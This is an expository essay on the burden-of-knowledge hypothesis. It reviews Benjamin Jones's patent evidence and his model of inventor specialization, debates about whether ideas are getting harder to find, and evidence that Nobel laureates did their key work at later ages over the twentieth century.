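# The burden of knowledge and the gap between frontier science and lay understanding

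## What the burden of knowledge is and which gaps it is said to widen

The burden of knowledge is the amount a newcomer to a field has to learn before they can contribute to it. The phrase also refers to the claim that this amount grows as discoveries accumulate, so each generation of scientists and inventors has more to learn than the last. Economists took up the idea in the 2000s, partly to explain why rich countries kept adding researchers without getting faster economic growth. If the claim is right, researchers should be training for longer or mastering less of their field, and they should need more colleagues to finish a project. The burden may also affect how much of a specialty people outside it can follow.

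The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, illustrates the idea with the microprocessor (a computer's central processing unit on a single chip), which took several people to invent. In the story, which he takes from the writer Michael Malone, Ted Hoff at Intel had the inspiration and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but they didn't know how to turn their architecture into a working chip design. Malone thought that probably only one person in the world did, Federico Faggin.

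Cass's longer account in *Chip Hall of Fame* (2018) mostly supports this. Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, wanted a set of chips, and its engineer Masatoshi Shima (whom Jones's version leaves out) proposed eight of them. Hoff cut the plan to four and wrote the specifications with Mazor. The project stopped in early 1970. Turning a specification into detailed diagrams of logic gates is a separate specialty, and nobody at Intel, which was busy with memory chips, could do it for a processor. Intel hired Faggin that April. He had built a computer from scratch at Olivetti and had helped develop the transistor technology that Intel's chips relied on. He finished the designs by the end of the year, with Shima checking the logic.

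Malone's "only one person in the world" is probably too strong. Cass writes that several organizations were close to a microprocessor by 1970, some of them much richer than Intel, and the Computer History Museum's *1971*, a page on the first such chips, credits two engineers at another firm with a six-chip flight computer for the F-14 fighter in 1970. The episode does support the narrower claim that two very capable engineers could not do the job next to their own, and their company found someone who could. A single story cannot show whether such divisions were more common in 1970 than in 1870.

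### The frontier and the climb to it

The knowledge frontier is what the best-informed specialists in a field know at a given time. New contributions start from there, because someone who starts with less knowledge will mostly rediscover what others have found. The burden of knowledge is the learning a newcomer needs to reach the frontier.

Jones argues that the knowledge built up by previous generations is a burden because it cannot be handed over the way a machine can. A machinist can sell a lathe but not thirty years' experience of turning metal. Economists call such skill and knowledge "human capital", and Jones stresses that people start life with very little of it and absorb more at a limited rate, so training takes up a good part of a life. Libraries help less than one might hope, because somebody still has to spend weeks understanding a recorded result before building on it.

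The stock of recorded knowledge can keep growing while the speed of learning and the length of a career stay roughly the same. Newcomers with more to learn before they reach the frontier can spend more years learning, or learn only what a narrower part of the frontier requires. Jones formally models how inventors trade off these two options.

### Three different gaps

People who worry about the growth of knowledge often have different gaps in mind: between a newcomer and the frontier of the field they want to enter, between one specialist and another, or between the frontier and the general public. Evidence about any one of these gaps reveals rather little about the other two.

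For newcomers, the natural measure is age at first contribution, meaning the age at which someone gets a first patent or publishes a first paper in a leading journal. If there is more to learn before reaching the frontier, that age should rise, and doctorates should probably lengthen too. Neither trend would be conclusive, because competition among many graduates for a few posts could delay first papers even if there were no more to learn than before. Jones answers this objection well by looking at training and breadth together. If the distance to the frontier were constant, people who study for longer should end up knowing a wider range of things. If they study for longer and know a narrower range, the obvious explanation is that the distance has grown. A flat age at first contribution wouldn't refute the burden either, since newcomers might be coping entirely by specializing.

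The gap between Hoff and Faggin was a gap between specialists. Signs that such gaps are widening would include inventors who change fields less often, projects that need more people with different training, and papers that scientists in neighboring fields cannot read.

The gap between the public and specialists is the hardest to measure because what both groups know changes. A survey that asks the public the same quiz questions for forty years tracks only the public's knowledge. People could know more science than their grandparents did and still be further behind the specialists. Besides growing in number, frontier concepts may increasingly conflict with intuitive theories, the explanations of motion, heat or living things that everyone picks up without being taught. Showing this would require comparing the concepts themselves across time, not just counting them.

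The three gaps can move in opposite directions. A good textbook helps students reach the frontier sooner but doesn't help people who never read it. Narrower training can keep the amount a newcomer must learn steady while widening the gap between specialists. Specialists are also laypeople in nearly all of science, which is perhaps why the gaps are so easy to confuse.

### An old worry

The usual image for cumulative knowledge comes from a letter that the Historical Society of Pennsylvania catalogues as *Isaac Newton letter to Robert Hooke, 1675* (1676 on the modern calendar, since the English new year then fell in March). Newton told Hooke that if he had seen further, it was by standing on the shoulders of giants. He meant to acknowledge a debt, and economists have generally read the line optimistically, to mean that knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get. Jones argues that people must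 first climb the giant by learning what is already known, and that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

By the early twentieth century the tone had changed. In *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1917) told a Munich audience that science had become more specialized than ever before and would remain so. He thought only strict specialists could hope to achieve something lasting. A scholar who worked in a neighbouring discipline could at best give its experts a useful question they might not have thought of, and had to accept that the work itself would remain very imperfect. José Ortega y Gasset was harsher in *The Revolt Of The Masses* (1930). His specialist is a "learned ignoramus" who knows one tiny corner of the universe and therefore speaks about politics, art and the other sciences with complete self-assurance. Weber was describing the gap between specialists, while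 Ortega complained that specialists do not notice when they have become laypeople. Neither measured anything, and Ortega relied on what his readers could see for themselves.

Measurement of science's growth began with Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science. *Is More Science Really Less Science?* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) recounts how his 1963 book, *Little Science, Big Science*, showed that the number of scientific publications had doubled every 10 to 15 years for at least a century. Price reasoned that nothing can double for ever. He expected growth to flatten out soon and bring on a "scientific doomsday", with fewer discoveries and a shortage of good science.

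### More papers, but not necessarily more to learn

The expected flattening did not happen. *Exponential Growth and the Shifting Global Center of Gravity of Science Production* (Zhang, Powell and Baker, 2015) reports slightly under 10,000 papers in a major index of scientific journals for 1900, about 50,000 for 1955, half a million for 1990 and about 1.1 million for 2011. Baker and colleagues put the total for 2020 at more than 3.5 million, excluding journals with little or no quality control.

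These figures probably don't form a single series. Zhang and colleagues give a growth rate of 3.49 percent a year between 1980 and 2011, and at that rate 1.1 million papers would have become about 1.5 million by 2020. The doubling times also differ. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 89 million digitized papers in which output doubled every 12 years from 1900 to 2015, while the numbers in Zhang and colleagues imply a doubling roughly every 16 years. Much depends on which journals are included. By any of these counts, though, scientists now publish at least a hundred times as many papers a year as they did in 1900.

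Most of that growth came from having more scientists, whose number doubled about every 11 years over the same period. Scientists who publish at all have averaged around two papers a year for most of the century, rising to about 2.5 since the 1980s. Baker and colleagues infer from this that a publishable result demands about as much intellect and skill as it ever did, which would count against the burden of knowledge. The inference looks weak to me only because papers per scientist can hold steady as teams grow, even if each paper takes more people's work.

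By their own count, the average collaborative paper had two or three authors in 1980 and six in 2010. If each of the six gets credit for a whole paper, output per head can hold steady while the number of papers divided by the number of scientists falls. The steady figure therefore can't rule out a heavier burden of knowledge, though the growth in team size doesn't prove one, since teams might have grown for reasons unrelated to learning.

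The growing number of papers does not prove that the burden is heavier, either. The papers are spread over far more specialties. Baker and colleagues count 92 mainstream journals in 1900 and about 9,500 in 2020, and a beginner needs only a few of them. Many papers also repeat or slightly refine earlier work. Baker and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Staša Milojević, who used distinct phrases in the titles of physics, astronomy and biomedical papers as a rough measure of ideas and found that new phrases did not keep pace with new papers.

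Later work can also make earlier work unnecessary to learn. James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 in twenty equations, and students now learn it as four. Compression means restating knowledge so that later learners can master it in less time. Jones allows that a future scientific revolution might compress a whole field and reduce the burden even as the stock of knowledge keeps growing. Better teaching would also shorten the time needed, though he suspects that human physiology limits how fast anyone can learn.

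### What researchers count instead

Since nobody can observe the burden directly, researchers look for its traces in the records that papers and patents leave behind.

Citations, the references from one paper or patent to earlier ones, are the most versatile of these. Jones traces a patent's citations to earlier patents, then traces the citations in those, and so on. The number of patents in the resulting tree gives a rough idea of how much knowledge the original patent builds on. His citation records begin only in 1975, and trees grow quickly as the records lengthen, so he compares patents with others from the same period. The method can therefore distinguish deep fields from shallow ones, but it is much less useful for showing that fields have become deeper over time.

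The patent office sorts inventions into classes, with 414 main ones in Jones's data. Jones counts a change of field when an inventor's consecutive patents fall in different classes, and fewer changes suggest narrower expertise. Because a class describes the patent rather than each inventor, a narrow specialist on a varied team may seem to work in many fields. Jones therefore applies this test only to people who invented alone.

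Coauthor counts, the number of names on a paper or patent, rise if narrower specialists have to pool what they know, but also if equipment gets more expensive or laboratories become more generous with authorship.

The disruption index needs more explanation. It is a citation measure of whether later researchers cite a paper instead of its sources or together with them. Take a paper P, which cites some older work, and suppose that five later papers cite P, its sources or both:

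| Later paper | Cites P? | Cites P's sources? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | +1 |
| B | yes | no | +1 |
| C | yes | no | +1 |
| D | yes | yes | −1 |
| E | no | yes | 0 |

The index is the sum of the scores divided by the number of later papers, here 2/5, or 0.4. If all five had cited P alone, the index would be +1 and P would count as fully disruptive, meaning that people who used it no longer felt the need to cite its sources. If all five had cited P along with its sources, the index would be −1 and P would count as consolidating. Paper E adds nothing to the sum but still counts as one of the five later papers, so a paper that later researchers mostly bypass ends up near zero.

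A low score does not mean that a paper is bad, and the index does not measure how long researchers had to study. The index will also fall if reference lists get longer, even if the science is just as original, because more of the papers that cite P will also cite P's sources.

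## Jones's model of how growing knowledge changes inventors' careers

Patents are useful for testing the burden of knowledge because each one lists a date, a technical class and the inventors' names. Jones used data on all 2.9 million ordinary ("utility") patents that the United States granted between 1963 and 1999. The data include names and citations only from 1975, so most of his tests use the 2.1 million patents from then on.

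The file has no birth dates, so Jones could not tell from it how old people were when they first patented. He looked up the dates on AnyBirthday.com, a public website that had records on 135 million Americans and required only a name and a zip code. Of the 224,152 inventors who had given a zip code, the site returned a single match for 56,281.

### Six facts about inventors

Jones found that inventors were getting slightly older when they first patented. Among people whose first patent in the data came between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age rose by 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors also switched fields less often. A little over half of their consecutive patents fell in different technical classes, and that share had a relative decline of about 6 percent per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period.

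The trends appear in most of the 36 technical categories into which Jones sorts the patents. Team size rises in all 36, field switching falls in 34, and age at first patent rises in 29. The age sample becomes small when divided among so many categories, and only 12 of the 29 rises are statistically significant.

Inventors who wait longer between patents are more likely to change fields, but the data miss long waits that begin near the end of the period. Someone who patented in 1975 had 24 years to patent again in a different field, while someone who patented in 1997 had two. Field switching would therefore seem to decline even if inventors' behaviour stayed the same. To deal with this, Jones kept only pairs of applications at most three years apart, and only patents that the office granted within three years. Without those restrictions, the decline would have appeared to be 9 percent per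 decade instead of 6.

The other three facts come from comparing fields, using the size of a patent's citation tree to measure depth. Patents with bigger trees had bigger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Solo inventors who had just patented something with a big tree were also less likely to switch fields. People in deep fields hardly started later, though one might expect them to. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including X-ray equipment and furniture. The highest average, 31.1, is based on only 12 people.

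The effects of depth on teams and switching are statistically clear but small. By Jones's basic estimate, a patent whose tree is one standard deviation larger than average has about 0.15 more inventors. The same increase lowers the switching rate, which is 55 percent, by less than one percentage point, or by nearly two points in the later years, when the citation records reach further back. Jones writes that among very deep patents each further standard deviation goes with one more inventor, but by his own coefficients this happens only about seven standard deviations above the average, where there can hardly be any patents. He rules out the possibility that the team-size result arises because bigger teams cite more, since if anything they cite slightly less.

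### How far to trust the ages

The birth dates cover only 7.5 percent of American inventors, and those inventors are not a random sample. Patents list zip codes only for inventors who had not signed over the rights by the time the patent was granted, so the sample leans toward people who had worked independently at least once. The website Jones used found birth dates for a quarter of the inventors with zip codes. Nobody outside the website knows why it could not find the rest, because its owners did not answer his questions about their sources. Jones shows that the sample looks much like other American inventors after he adjusts for ownership and team size, which is somewhat reassuring.

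The rise in inventors' age at first patent is estimated from 6,541 people. It totals less than a year between 1985 and 1999, and the calendar year explains under 1 percent of the variation in their ages. Jones sensibly restricted the ages to 25–35, because the file has names only from 1975 on, and a fifty-year-old who first appears in it in 1985 may well have patented before 1975. But the restriction excludes late starters, and he found no rise when he looked at age ranges beginning at 35.

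It also makes the similarity between fields less surprising. Jones's comparison included only people who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33, and the average for such a group will usually be near the middle of that range. A field in which many people start at 40 would still look normal, because the comparison leaves those people out.

Population change may also account for part of the trend. American births rose through most of the 1950s and fell through most of the 1960s, so the population aged 25 to 35 had more people near the younger end of that range in 1985 and more near the older end in 1999. This shift would raise the average age of new inventors even if careers hadn't changed. Jones's controls for field, ownership and team size don't remove this effect. But he reports similar trends within narrower age ranges, such as 25 to 30, where the effect should be much weaker, so it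 probably can't explain the whole rise.

Of the three trends, then, the growth of teams has by far the best support and the rise in age has the weakest.

### The inventor's choice

An informal version of the burden of knowledge would explain most of these facts, but not why people in deep fields start at the same age as everyone else. Jones built a formal model largely to account for that.

The model economy has two careers. Production workers earn a wage and need no education. Inventors pay for an education at the start of their lives and then earn royalties on their ideas until they die. Each person takes the career with the higher expected lifetime income.

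An inventor first picks an area of application, such as aircraft or drugs. Jones pictures the basic knowledge beneath each area as a circle. For aircraft, the points around the circle would include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. The inventor chooses an arc of the circle to learn, and its length, b, is their breadth of expertise as a share of the whole. Someone with b = 0.25 commands a quarter of what lies beneath the area. The total amount of knowledge on the circle is the depth of knowledge, D. The inventor therefore has to learn an amount b × D, at a cost of

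E = (bD)^ε

where E is spending on education and ε (epsilon) determines how steeply the cost rises. With ε = 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Depth grows with the economy:

D = D̂ × X^δ

Here X is productivity, the output of one production worker, and D̂ is a constant that is high for areas like aircraft and low for areas like amusement devices. The exponent δ (delta) is the percentage by which depth grows when productivity grows by 1 percent. Jones assumes this link between depth and productivity and has no direct measurement of D or δ.

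In return for the education, inventors get ideas, at a rate

λ = Â × X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

The rate, λ (lambda), has four ingredients:

- Â is a constant for how promising the area is.
- X^χ captures the effect of existing technology. If χ (chi) is positive, earlier inventions make new ones easier to find, and if it is negative, people are using up the good ideas.
- L is the number of inventors working in the same specialty. They partly duplicate each other's work, and σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much that costs each of them.
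- b^β is the reward for breadth. Jones takes β (beta) to be positive because people who know more facts and methods have more to combine.

Every idea adds the same amount to productivity, and its inventor collects a royalty for each production worker who uses it until the patent expires.

A team can carry out an idea only if its members together know the whole circle. An inventor who knows all of it can work alone. If each inventor knows a fraction b of the circle, the team needs 1/b people, rounded up, so inventors who each know 40 percent work in threes. Jones assumes that putting a team together costs nothing and that whoever had the idea keeps the income from it.

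### Why education comes out equal across fields

If drugs required far more learning than toys but inventors earned the same royalties in both, everyone would go into toys. As inventors crowd into toys, they duplicate one another's work and each earns less. The crowding stops when a new inventor can expect the same lifetime income, after paying for education, in either area. Crowding also offsets differences in opportunity, because a more promising area attracts more inventors.

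Now consider how broad an education to buy. Write R for an inventor's expected lifetime royalties. Making b 1 percent larger raises R by β percent and raises the education bill by ε percent. The inventor should keep broadening until the extra royalties only just cover the extra cost, which happens when

β × R = ε × E

Education therefore costs inventors the share β/ε of their lifetime royalties in every area. Jones assumes that β is smaller than ε, since otherwise learning more would always be profitable. The amount left after paying for education is also the same in every area, because people move between areas until it is. Since the share and the remainder are both equal across areas, E must be equal too.

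Inventors who spend the same on education learn the same total amount, breadth times depth (bD), so those in an area with twice the depth have half the breadth. They also need larger teams. This matches Jones's comparison of fields, in which inventors in fields with deeper knowledge are more specialized and work in bigger teams, but get their first patent at similar ages.

The exact equality depends on the formulas Jones chose, in which a 1 percent change in breadth always has a fixed percentage effect on ideas and another on costs. With other formulas, education would differ somewhat from field to field. E is also an amount of money, while the data are ages. Jones says a more complicated version that uses years of study gives the same predictions about inventors.

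### When breadth shrinks

Over time, lifetime incomes grow in proportion to productivity. Education takes a fixed share of income, so E also grows in proportion to X. The amount people learn then grows as X^(1/ε), while depth grows as X^δ. Breadth is the amount learned divided by depth, so it changes as X^(1/ε − δ) and shrinks only if δ is larger than 1/ε.

This example uses ε = 2 and δ = 0.8, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, and starts with inventors who each know half the circle.

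| | At the start | Productivity doubles | It doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, X | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Spending on education, E | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge that each inventor acquires, bD | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Depth of knowledge, D | 1 | 1.74 | 3.03 |
| Breadth relative to the start | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Breadth as a share of the circle, b | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Team size, 1/b rounded up | 2 | 3 | 4 |

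Each generation in the table learns more than the one before but knows a smaller share of its field. Team size changes in jumps because it is rounded to a whole number. For example, two inventors who each began with 70 percent of the circle would each still have 57 percent after the first doubling and could still work as a pair.

A growing stock of knowledge does not by itself make inventors more specialized. With δ = 0.4, depth still rises by 32 percent when productivity doubles, but inventors learn 41 percent more, so their breadth increases by 7 percent. They are less specialized than their predecessors despite facing a heavier burden of knowledge.

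In Jones's 2005 working paper, inventors in the model study more because growing markets make ideas worth more, whether or not the frontier has moved further away. So a later first patent is not by itself evidence of a heavier burden, even by his own theory. His case depends on the fall in field switching, which is also the finding with the larger sample.

### What this does to economic growth

Productivity grows by the sum of what all living inventors add to it. For growth to stay at a steady rate g, that sum has to grow as fast as productivity itself, and several things affect it. The number of inventors grows with the population, at a rate g_L. Crowding takes back a part of that, σ × g_L. Better technology changes each inventor's output at the rate χ × g. Narrower expertise reduces it at the rate β(δ − 1/ε) × g. Together:

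g = (1 − σ)g_L + χg − β(δ − 1/ε)g

and solving for g gives Jones's growth equation:

g = (1 − σ)g_L / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

Suppose, for illustration, that ε = 2 and δ = 0.8, as before, and that β = 1, σ = 0.2, χ = 0.5 and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Productivity then grows by 0.8/0.8 = 1 percent a year. If depth grew only fast enough to leave breadth unchanged (δ = 0.5), productivity would grow by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 percent a year.

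In this economy, the research workforce keeps expanding but growth never speeds up, which is the puzzle Jones wanted to explain. The equation also implies that if the population stops growing, g_L is zero and so is long-run growth.

In Jones's model, narrowing does damage only because narrower inventors have fewer ideas. The model leaves out the difficulties of teamwork, such as meetings, quarrels over credit and the trouble of finding a collaborator. How much narrowing matters therefore depends on β, which Jones doesn't estimate. If β is close to zero, the Renaissance man could disappear and almost no one would be worse off. Jones's patent data support the claim that inventors have narrowed, but they don't show how much this has slowed growth.

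### Have the easy ideas run out?

A rival explanation for flat growth is that people found the easy ideas first. Economists call this "fishing out", and in Jones's equation it corresponds to a low or negative χ. A low χ and a heavy burden enlarge the denominator in the same way, so economists cannot distinguish them using growth figures alone. Jones suggests that the burden may be the real process behind what looks like fishing out, or that both may be happening at once.

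The best-known evidence that research is getting less productive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Charles Jones (a different Jones) and colleagues. They treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Across industries, products and firms, they find that there are more researchers but that each produces much less growth. Their standard example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

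That result fits either explanation. Chip designers might need more colleagues because the easy improvements are gone, or because each designer now masters a smaller part of the chip, as Hoff and Faggin already did. The evidence on breadth can help separate the two. In Jones's model, whether breadth shrinks or grows depends on whether δ exceeds 1/ε, not on χ. Exhausting the good ideas therefore slows growth but can't make inventors narrow their expertise when they would otherwise broaden it. So if one accepts the model, the decline in field switching points to a burden of knowledge, whatever else is happening. This isn't proof, because a different model could assume that the remaining ideas are the ones that need many specialties.

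More recent work suggests there may be no shortage of ideas to explain. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patenting of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose, while the average firm's growth, after accounting for its patents, fell. An earlier draft by Fort and colleagues also reported little sign of a long-run decline in high-quality patents.

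This is a problem for Jones as well as for Bloom and colleagues. Jones cites older studies that found falling patents per researcher, and says a burden of knowledge would explain the decline. He could answer that the burden makes ideas smaller instead of rarer, and he says his main results still hold in that version of the model. But Fort and colleagues also found that the link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady, which is hard to reconcile with shrinking ideas. A better reply might be that firms have become more willing to patent, so patent counts overstate the number of ideas. Either way, Fort and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Jones's evidence about careers. Inventors may well have become more specialized without becoming less productive, which is what a small β would mean.

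If growth is slow because of problems that arise after invention, the reasons are probably commercial or political. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. A forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, takes a middle position that seems sensible. It argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and the growth rate depends on the balance. The post adds that growth has mostly accelerated over the long run, so people's improvement at finding ideas has usually outweighed the increasing difficulty.

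### "Against the burden of knowledge"

The fullest informal criticism of Jones's idea is a forum essay, *Against the burden of knowledge*. It follows an earlier post, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, which disputed Bloom and colleagues' reading of their data. The essayist admits that the earlier post showed only that something was getting harder, not what. The new essay accepts that researchers are getting older, becoming more specialized and working in bigger teams, but makes three arguments against blaming the growth of knowledge for these trends.

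One objection is that knowledge often doesn't accumulate. By the fifteenth century, astronomers who used Ptolemy's Earth-centred system had to master an enormous set of epicycles, the extra loops that made the planets' predicted paths match observations. Then Copernicus put the Sun in the middle. His first version predicted the planets less well, but later astronomers could improve it by changing circles to ellipses, which required no epicycles. The essayist thinks the moves from Newton to Einstein and from alchemy to chemistry similarly reduced what people had to learn, and says there are thousands of other cases.

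Readers of the essay pointed out that Ptolemy is an extreme case, because his system was simply wrong, whereas students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's. They also pointed out that the person who replaces a theory usually has to know it well enough to show why the new one is better, so it is later generations who are spared learning the old theory. Kepler, who introduced elliptical orbits, also relied on Tycho Brahe's decades of observations, which were accumulated knowledge of a different kind.

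None of this really contradicts Jones. His working paper leaves open whether δ is positive or negative, because new ideas may replace or simplify old ones. He and the essayist disagree about how often that happens. The essayist lists famous cases, while Jones found that solo inventors became less likely to switch fields in 34 of 36 technical categories over nearly two decades. Jones's evidence is more useful for judging the average, though two decades is a short time by the standards of scientific revolutions.

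The essayist makes a better point about tools. A software entrepreneur doesn't need to learn semiconductor physics, because the people who designed the laptop have already applied it. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Specialists who exchange such tools get further than they could alone, so specialization needn't slow progress.

Depth should include only what someone has to know to make the next contribution, so a new discovery need not add to it. Good tools keep that amount down, but they help least when people want to improve the tool itself, as with Intel's processor.

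In Jones's model, teams don't slow anyone down, but specialization still hurts growth because each person has less knowledge to combine. The essayist also overlooks this, assuming that specialization is a problem only if it forces people into big teams that slow them down. A biologist who buys a microscope gets better images but not the physicist's stock of ideas. The size of that loss again depends on β, and neither Jones nor the essayist can say how large it is.

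The last argument is that universities have decayed. On this view, reviewers and grant committees favour an established group that gets older every year, funders prefer safe and laborious projects, and the growing number of applicants has added hurdles. These changes would make academics older and more specialised even if there were no more to learn than before, and better institutions could reverse the trend.

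Institutional decay is a serious alternative explanation for academics, but it fits Jones's inventors badly. Corporations own about 80 percent of the patents in his data, and people in company laboratories don't usually depend on peer reviewers. Team size rises in all seven of his categories of owner. It rises fastest among American non-government owners, most of which are companies, and slowest on patents whose inventors had kept the rights. Institutional decay also doesn't obviously explain why teams are larger on patents with larger citation trees, although that effect is small. Companies may have bad habits of their own, such as putting more names on a patent, which could explain some of the growth in teams but not why people who invent alone change fields less.

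The essayist concludes that the burden probably doesn't account for much of the gap between research spending and growth. That may be right, and the results of Fort and colleagues make it more plausible. But the essay's arguments are mostly about whether the burden exists, rather than how much of the gap it accounts for.

### Ways out

Jones describes two ways growth could continue without a constantly increasing number of researchers. One is that technological opportunities improve fast enough to offset inventors' narrowing expertise. In the example above, χ would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.3. At that point the denominator of the growth equation is zero, and a fixed number of researchers could sustain growth. Jones sees no sign of such an improvement in the twentieth-century data, but he doesn't rule it out for the future.

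The other is to make existing knowledge easier to acquire, through a simplifying revolution or better teaching. By the model's equations, with ε = 2 and δ = 0.8, a revolution that removed about a fifth of a field's depth would undo the narrowing from one doubling of productivity. Narrowing would then resume at the old pace unless the revolution had also changed δ.

Faster teaching has a similar effect. Jones thinks it makes schooling a central question for growth, including teachers' pay, curriculum design and whether future inventors need a liberal arts education. One reader of the forum essay suggested letting the quickest children learn at their own speed long before university. A single reform of that kind would make every later generation of inventors broader than it would otherwise have been, but breadth would still decline. To hold breadth constant in the example, the cost of teaching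 a given amount of knowledge would have to fall by about a third each time productivity doubled.

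## Evidence that scientists make their first major contributions later

The rise in inventors' age at first patent was the weakest of the trends in Jones's patent data. Nobel Prizes offer a much longer record. Each one goes, in principle, to a particular discovery, and biographies usually show how old the laureate was when they made it. But prize-winning work is rarely a scientist's first contribution. If laureates now do that work at an older age, they may be starting later, or starting at the same age and peaking later.

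Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, studied the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics and 286 inventors made their major contributions. The inventors were those credited with important advances in two almanacs of technology. Only 7 percent of these twentieth-century achievements came by the age of 26, when the physicist Paul Dirac did his prize-winning work, while 42 percent came in people's thirties and 30 percent in their forties.

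The average age at which people did their great work rose over the twentieth century by 5.8 years for laureates and 4.9 years for inventors. When Jones compared people in the same field and from the same country, the rise was about 8 years for both groups. The unadjusted increases are smaller because great work shifted toward fields and countries where people tend to do it young.

### An older population or a later start

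Discoverers might be older simply because the population is older. Suppose every researcher is either 30 or 50, and people of both ages are equally likely to make a great discovery. With two 30-year-olds for every 50-year-old, the average age at discovery is 36.7. If the population ages until the two groups are the same size, the average rises to 40, although no one's abilities or training have changed. The average would also rise to 40 if there were still twice as many 30-year-olds but half of them were still studying. Discoverers' ages alone don't show which change happened, so Jones added US census data on the number of people of each age.

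In his model, the share of a year's discoveries that people of age a make is

p(a) × x(a) / (the sum of p × x over all ages)

where p(a) is the share of the population who are that age, and x(a) is their "innovation potential", meaning how likely they are to make a great discovery compared with people of other ages. Jones treats x(a) as the product of two curves. One is the fraction of people who have finished their training and started active research by age a:

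S(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − μ)/ω))

One curve rises from 0 to 1 around the average starting age, μ (mu), and ω (omega) determines how gradual the rise is. The other describes how ability and effort decline in later life. Jones let the midpoint of each curve change over the century and looked for the values that made the actual ages of 294 American-born innovators most probable.

He found that the average starting age rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, while the decline in later life did not shift. These estimates imply that almost nine in ten future great innovators had started by age 28 in 1900, compared with only about one in five in 2000. The result hardly depends on whether p describes all Americans, all workers, or only scientists and engineers. Scientists and engineers are the most suitable comparison, but the 1900 census sample contains just 56 of them.

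The eight-year delay is an uncertain estimate, and even its most precise version is compatible with a delay of anywhere from 3 to 14 years. When Jones let the spread of starting ages change as well as the average, the estimated delay fell to about six years and was only borderline statistically significant. When Jones used all 738 innovators worldwide, the estimate was between five and six years and much more precise, but this required assuming that other countries had the same mix of ages as the United States.

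He also relies on finding no change in later life. If experience had become more valuable, or better health had kept people creative for longer, he would expect more discoveries late in careers as well as fewer early ones. His main estimates put the late change at zero with a margin of error below a hundredth of a year, which looks far too small for 294 people. The versions that let the spread change put it at one to three years, with standard errors of three to seven years, so he could easily have missed a late shift of several years.

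Innovators who start later but don't finish later have shorter careers, and Jones estimates that this reduced their lifetime potential by 30 percent over the century. By his rough calculation, the average research worker's contribution to productivity growth fell by nearly 70 percent in the same period, so he attributes almost half of the fall to shorter careers. That share seems high, because shorter careers would only bring output down from 100 to 70, and something else would have to cut it by more than half, to just over 30. The 30 percent figure also assumes that people in their prime were as creative in 2000 as in 1900, because the model only compares ages with one another.

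Jones also uses athletes to check the effect of an older population. The rules of their sports stay the same, so each generation presumably has no more to learn than the last. He found no trend in the age of baseball's most valuable players since 1911, or of world-record breakers in track and field since 1908. But no one in either group was over 40, whereas 41 percent of the great achievements in science and technology came after that age. More 50-year-olds in the population could therefore make laureates older without affecting the age of athletes. Jones admits that the comparison is not fully satisfactory, and the census model is much better evidence.

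### Physics, chemistry and medicine

Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, studied 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine and found that the field with the youngest laureates changed over time. Earlier researchers had mostly compared fields, usually concluding that physicists peak before chemists and medical scientists. Physicists did have the lowest average age at the time of their prize-winning work over the whole twentieth century, but they had the highest by its end.

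| Field | Average age, work done by 1905 | Average age, work done from 1985 | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

These differences are larger than the trend in Jones's earlier study partly because they compare only the two ends of the century. They are also imprecise, with standard errors of three to four years, but they are much larger than the differences between fields, which never exceed three years over the whole century. Most of the variation in age is between individuals. Changes over time within fields account for about 12 percent, and fixed differences between fields for 2.5 percent.

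Before 1905, people under 30 did about a fifth of the Nobel Prize-winning work in each field. By the end of the 20th century, they did almost none. The share that laureates had done by age 40 also fell, from 60 percent to 19 percent in physics and from about two thirds to almost nothing in chemistry.

Discoveries before 30 became rare in medicine too, but unlike in the other fields, the share of work done by 40 shows no substantial trend. Much of the rise in medicine's average age of discovery must therefore have come from discoveries after 40 shifting to still later ages, which is at least as consistent with an older workforce as with a later start. Jones and Weinberg report that population change does not explain the loss of early discoveries. It could still explain much of the shift after 40.

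### When physicists got younger

Physics laureates at first did their prize-winning work at increasingly young ages, while physicists were developing quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the atomic scale. The share of prize-winning work by people under 30 peaked at 31 percent around 1923, and the share by people under 40 peaked at 78 percent around 1934. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he worked out his version of the theory in 1925, which was not especially young for the time. Wolfgang Pauli and Dirac did their prize-winning work at 25 and 26.

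If newcomers start late because there is so much to learn, they should be able to start earlier when some of that knowledge stops mattering. This prediction is a useful test of the burden of knowledge. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Within four years he had made two of the century's major contributions to physics, so the gap in his education can't have held him back much.

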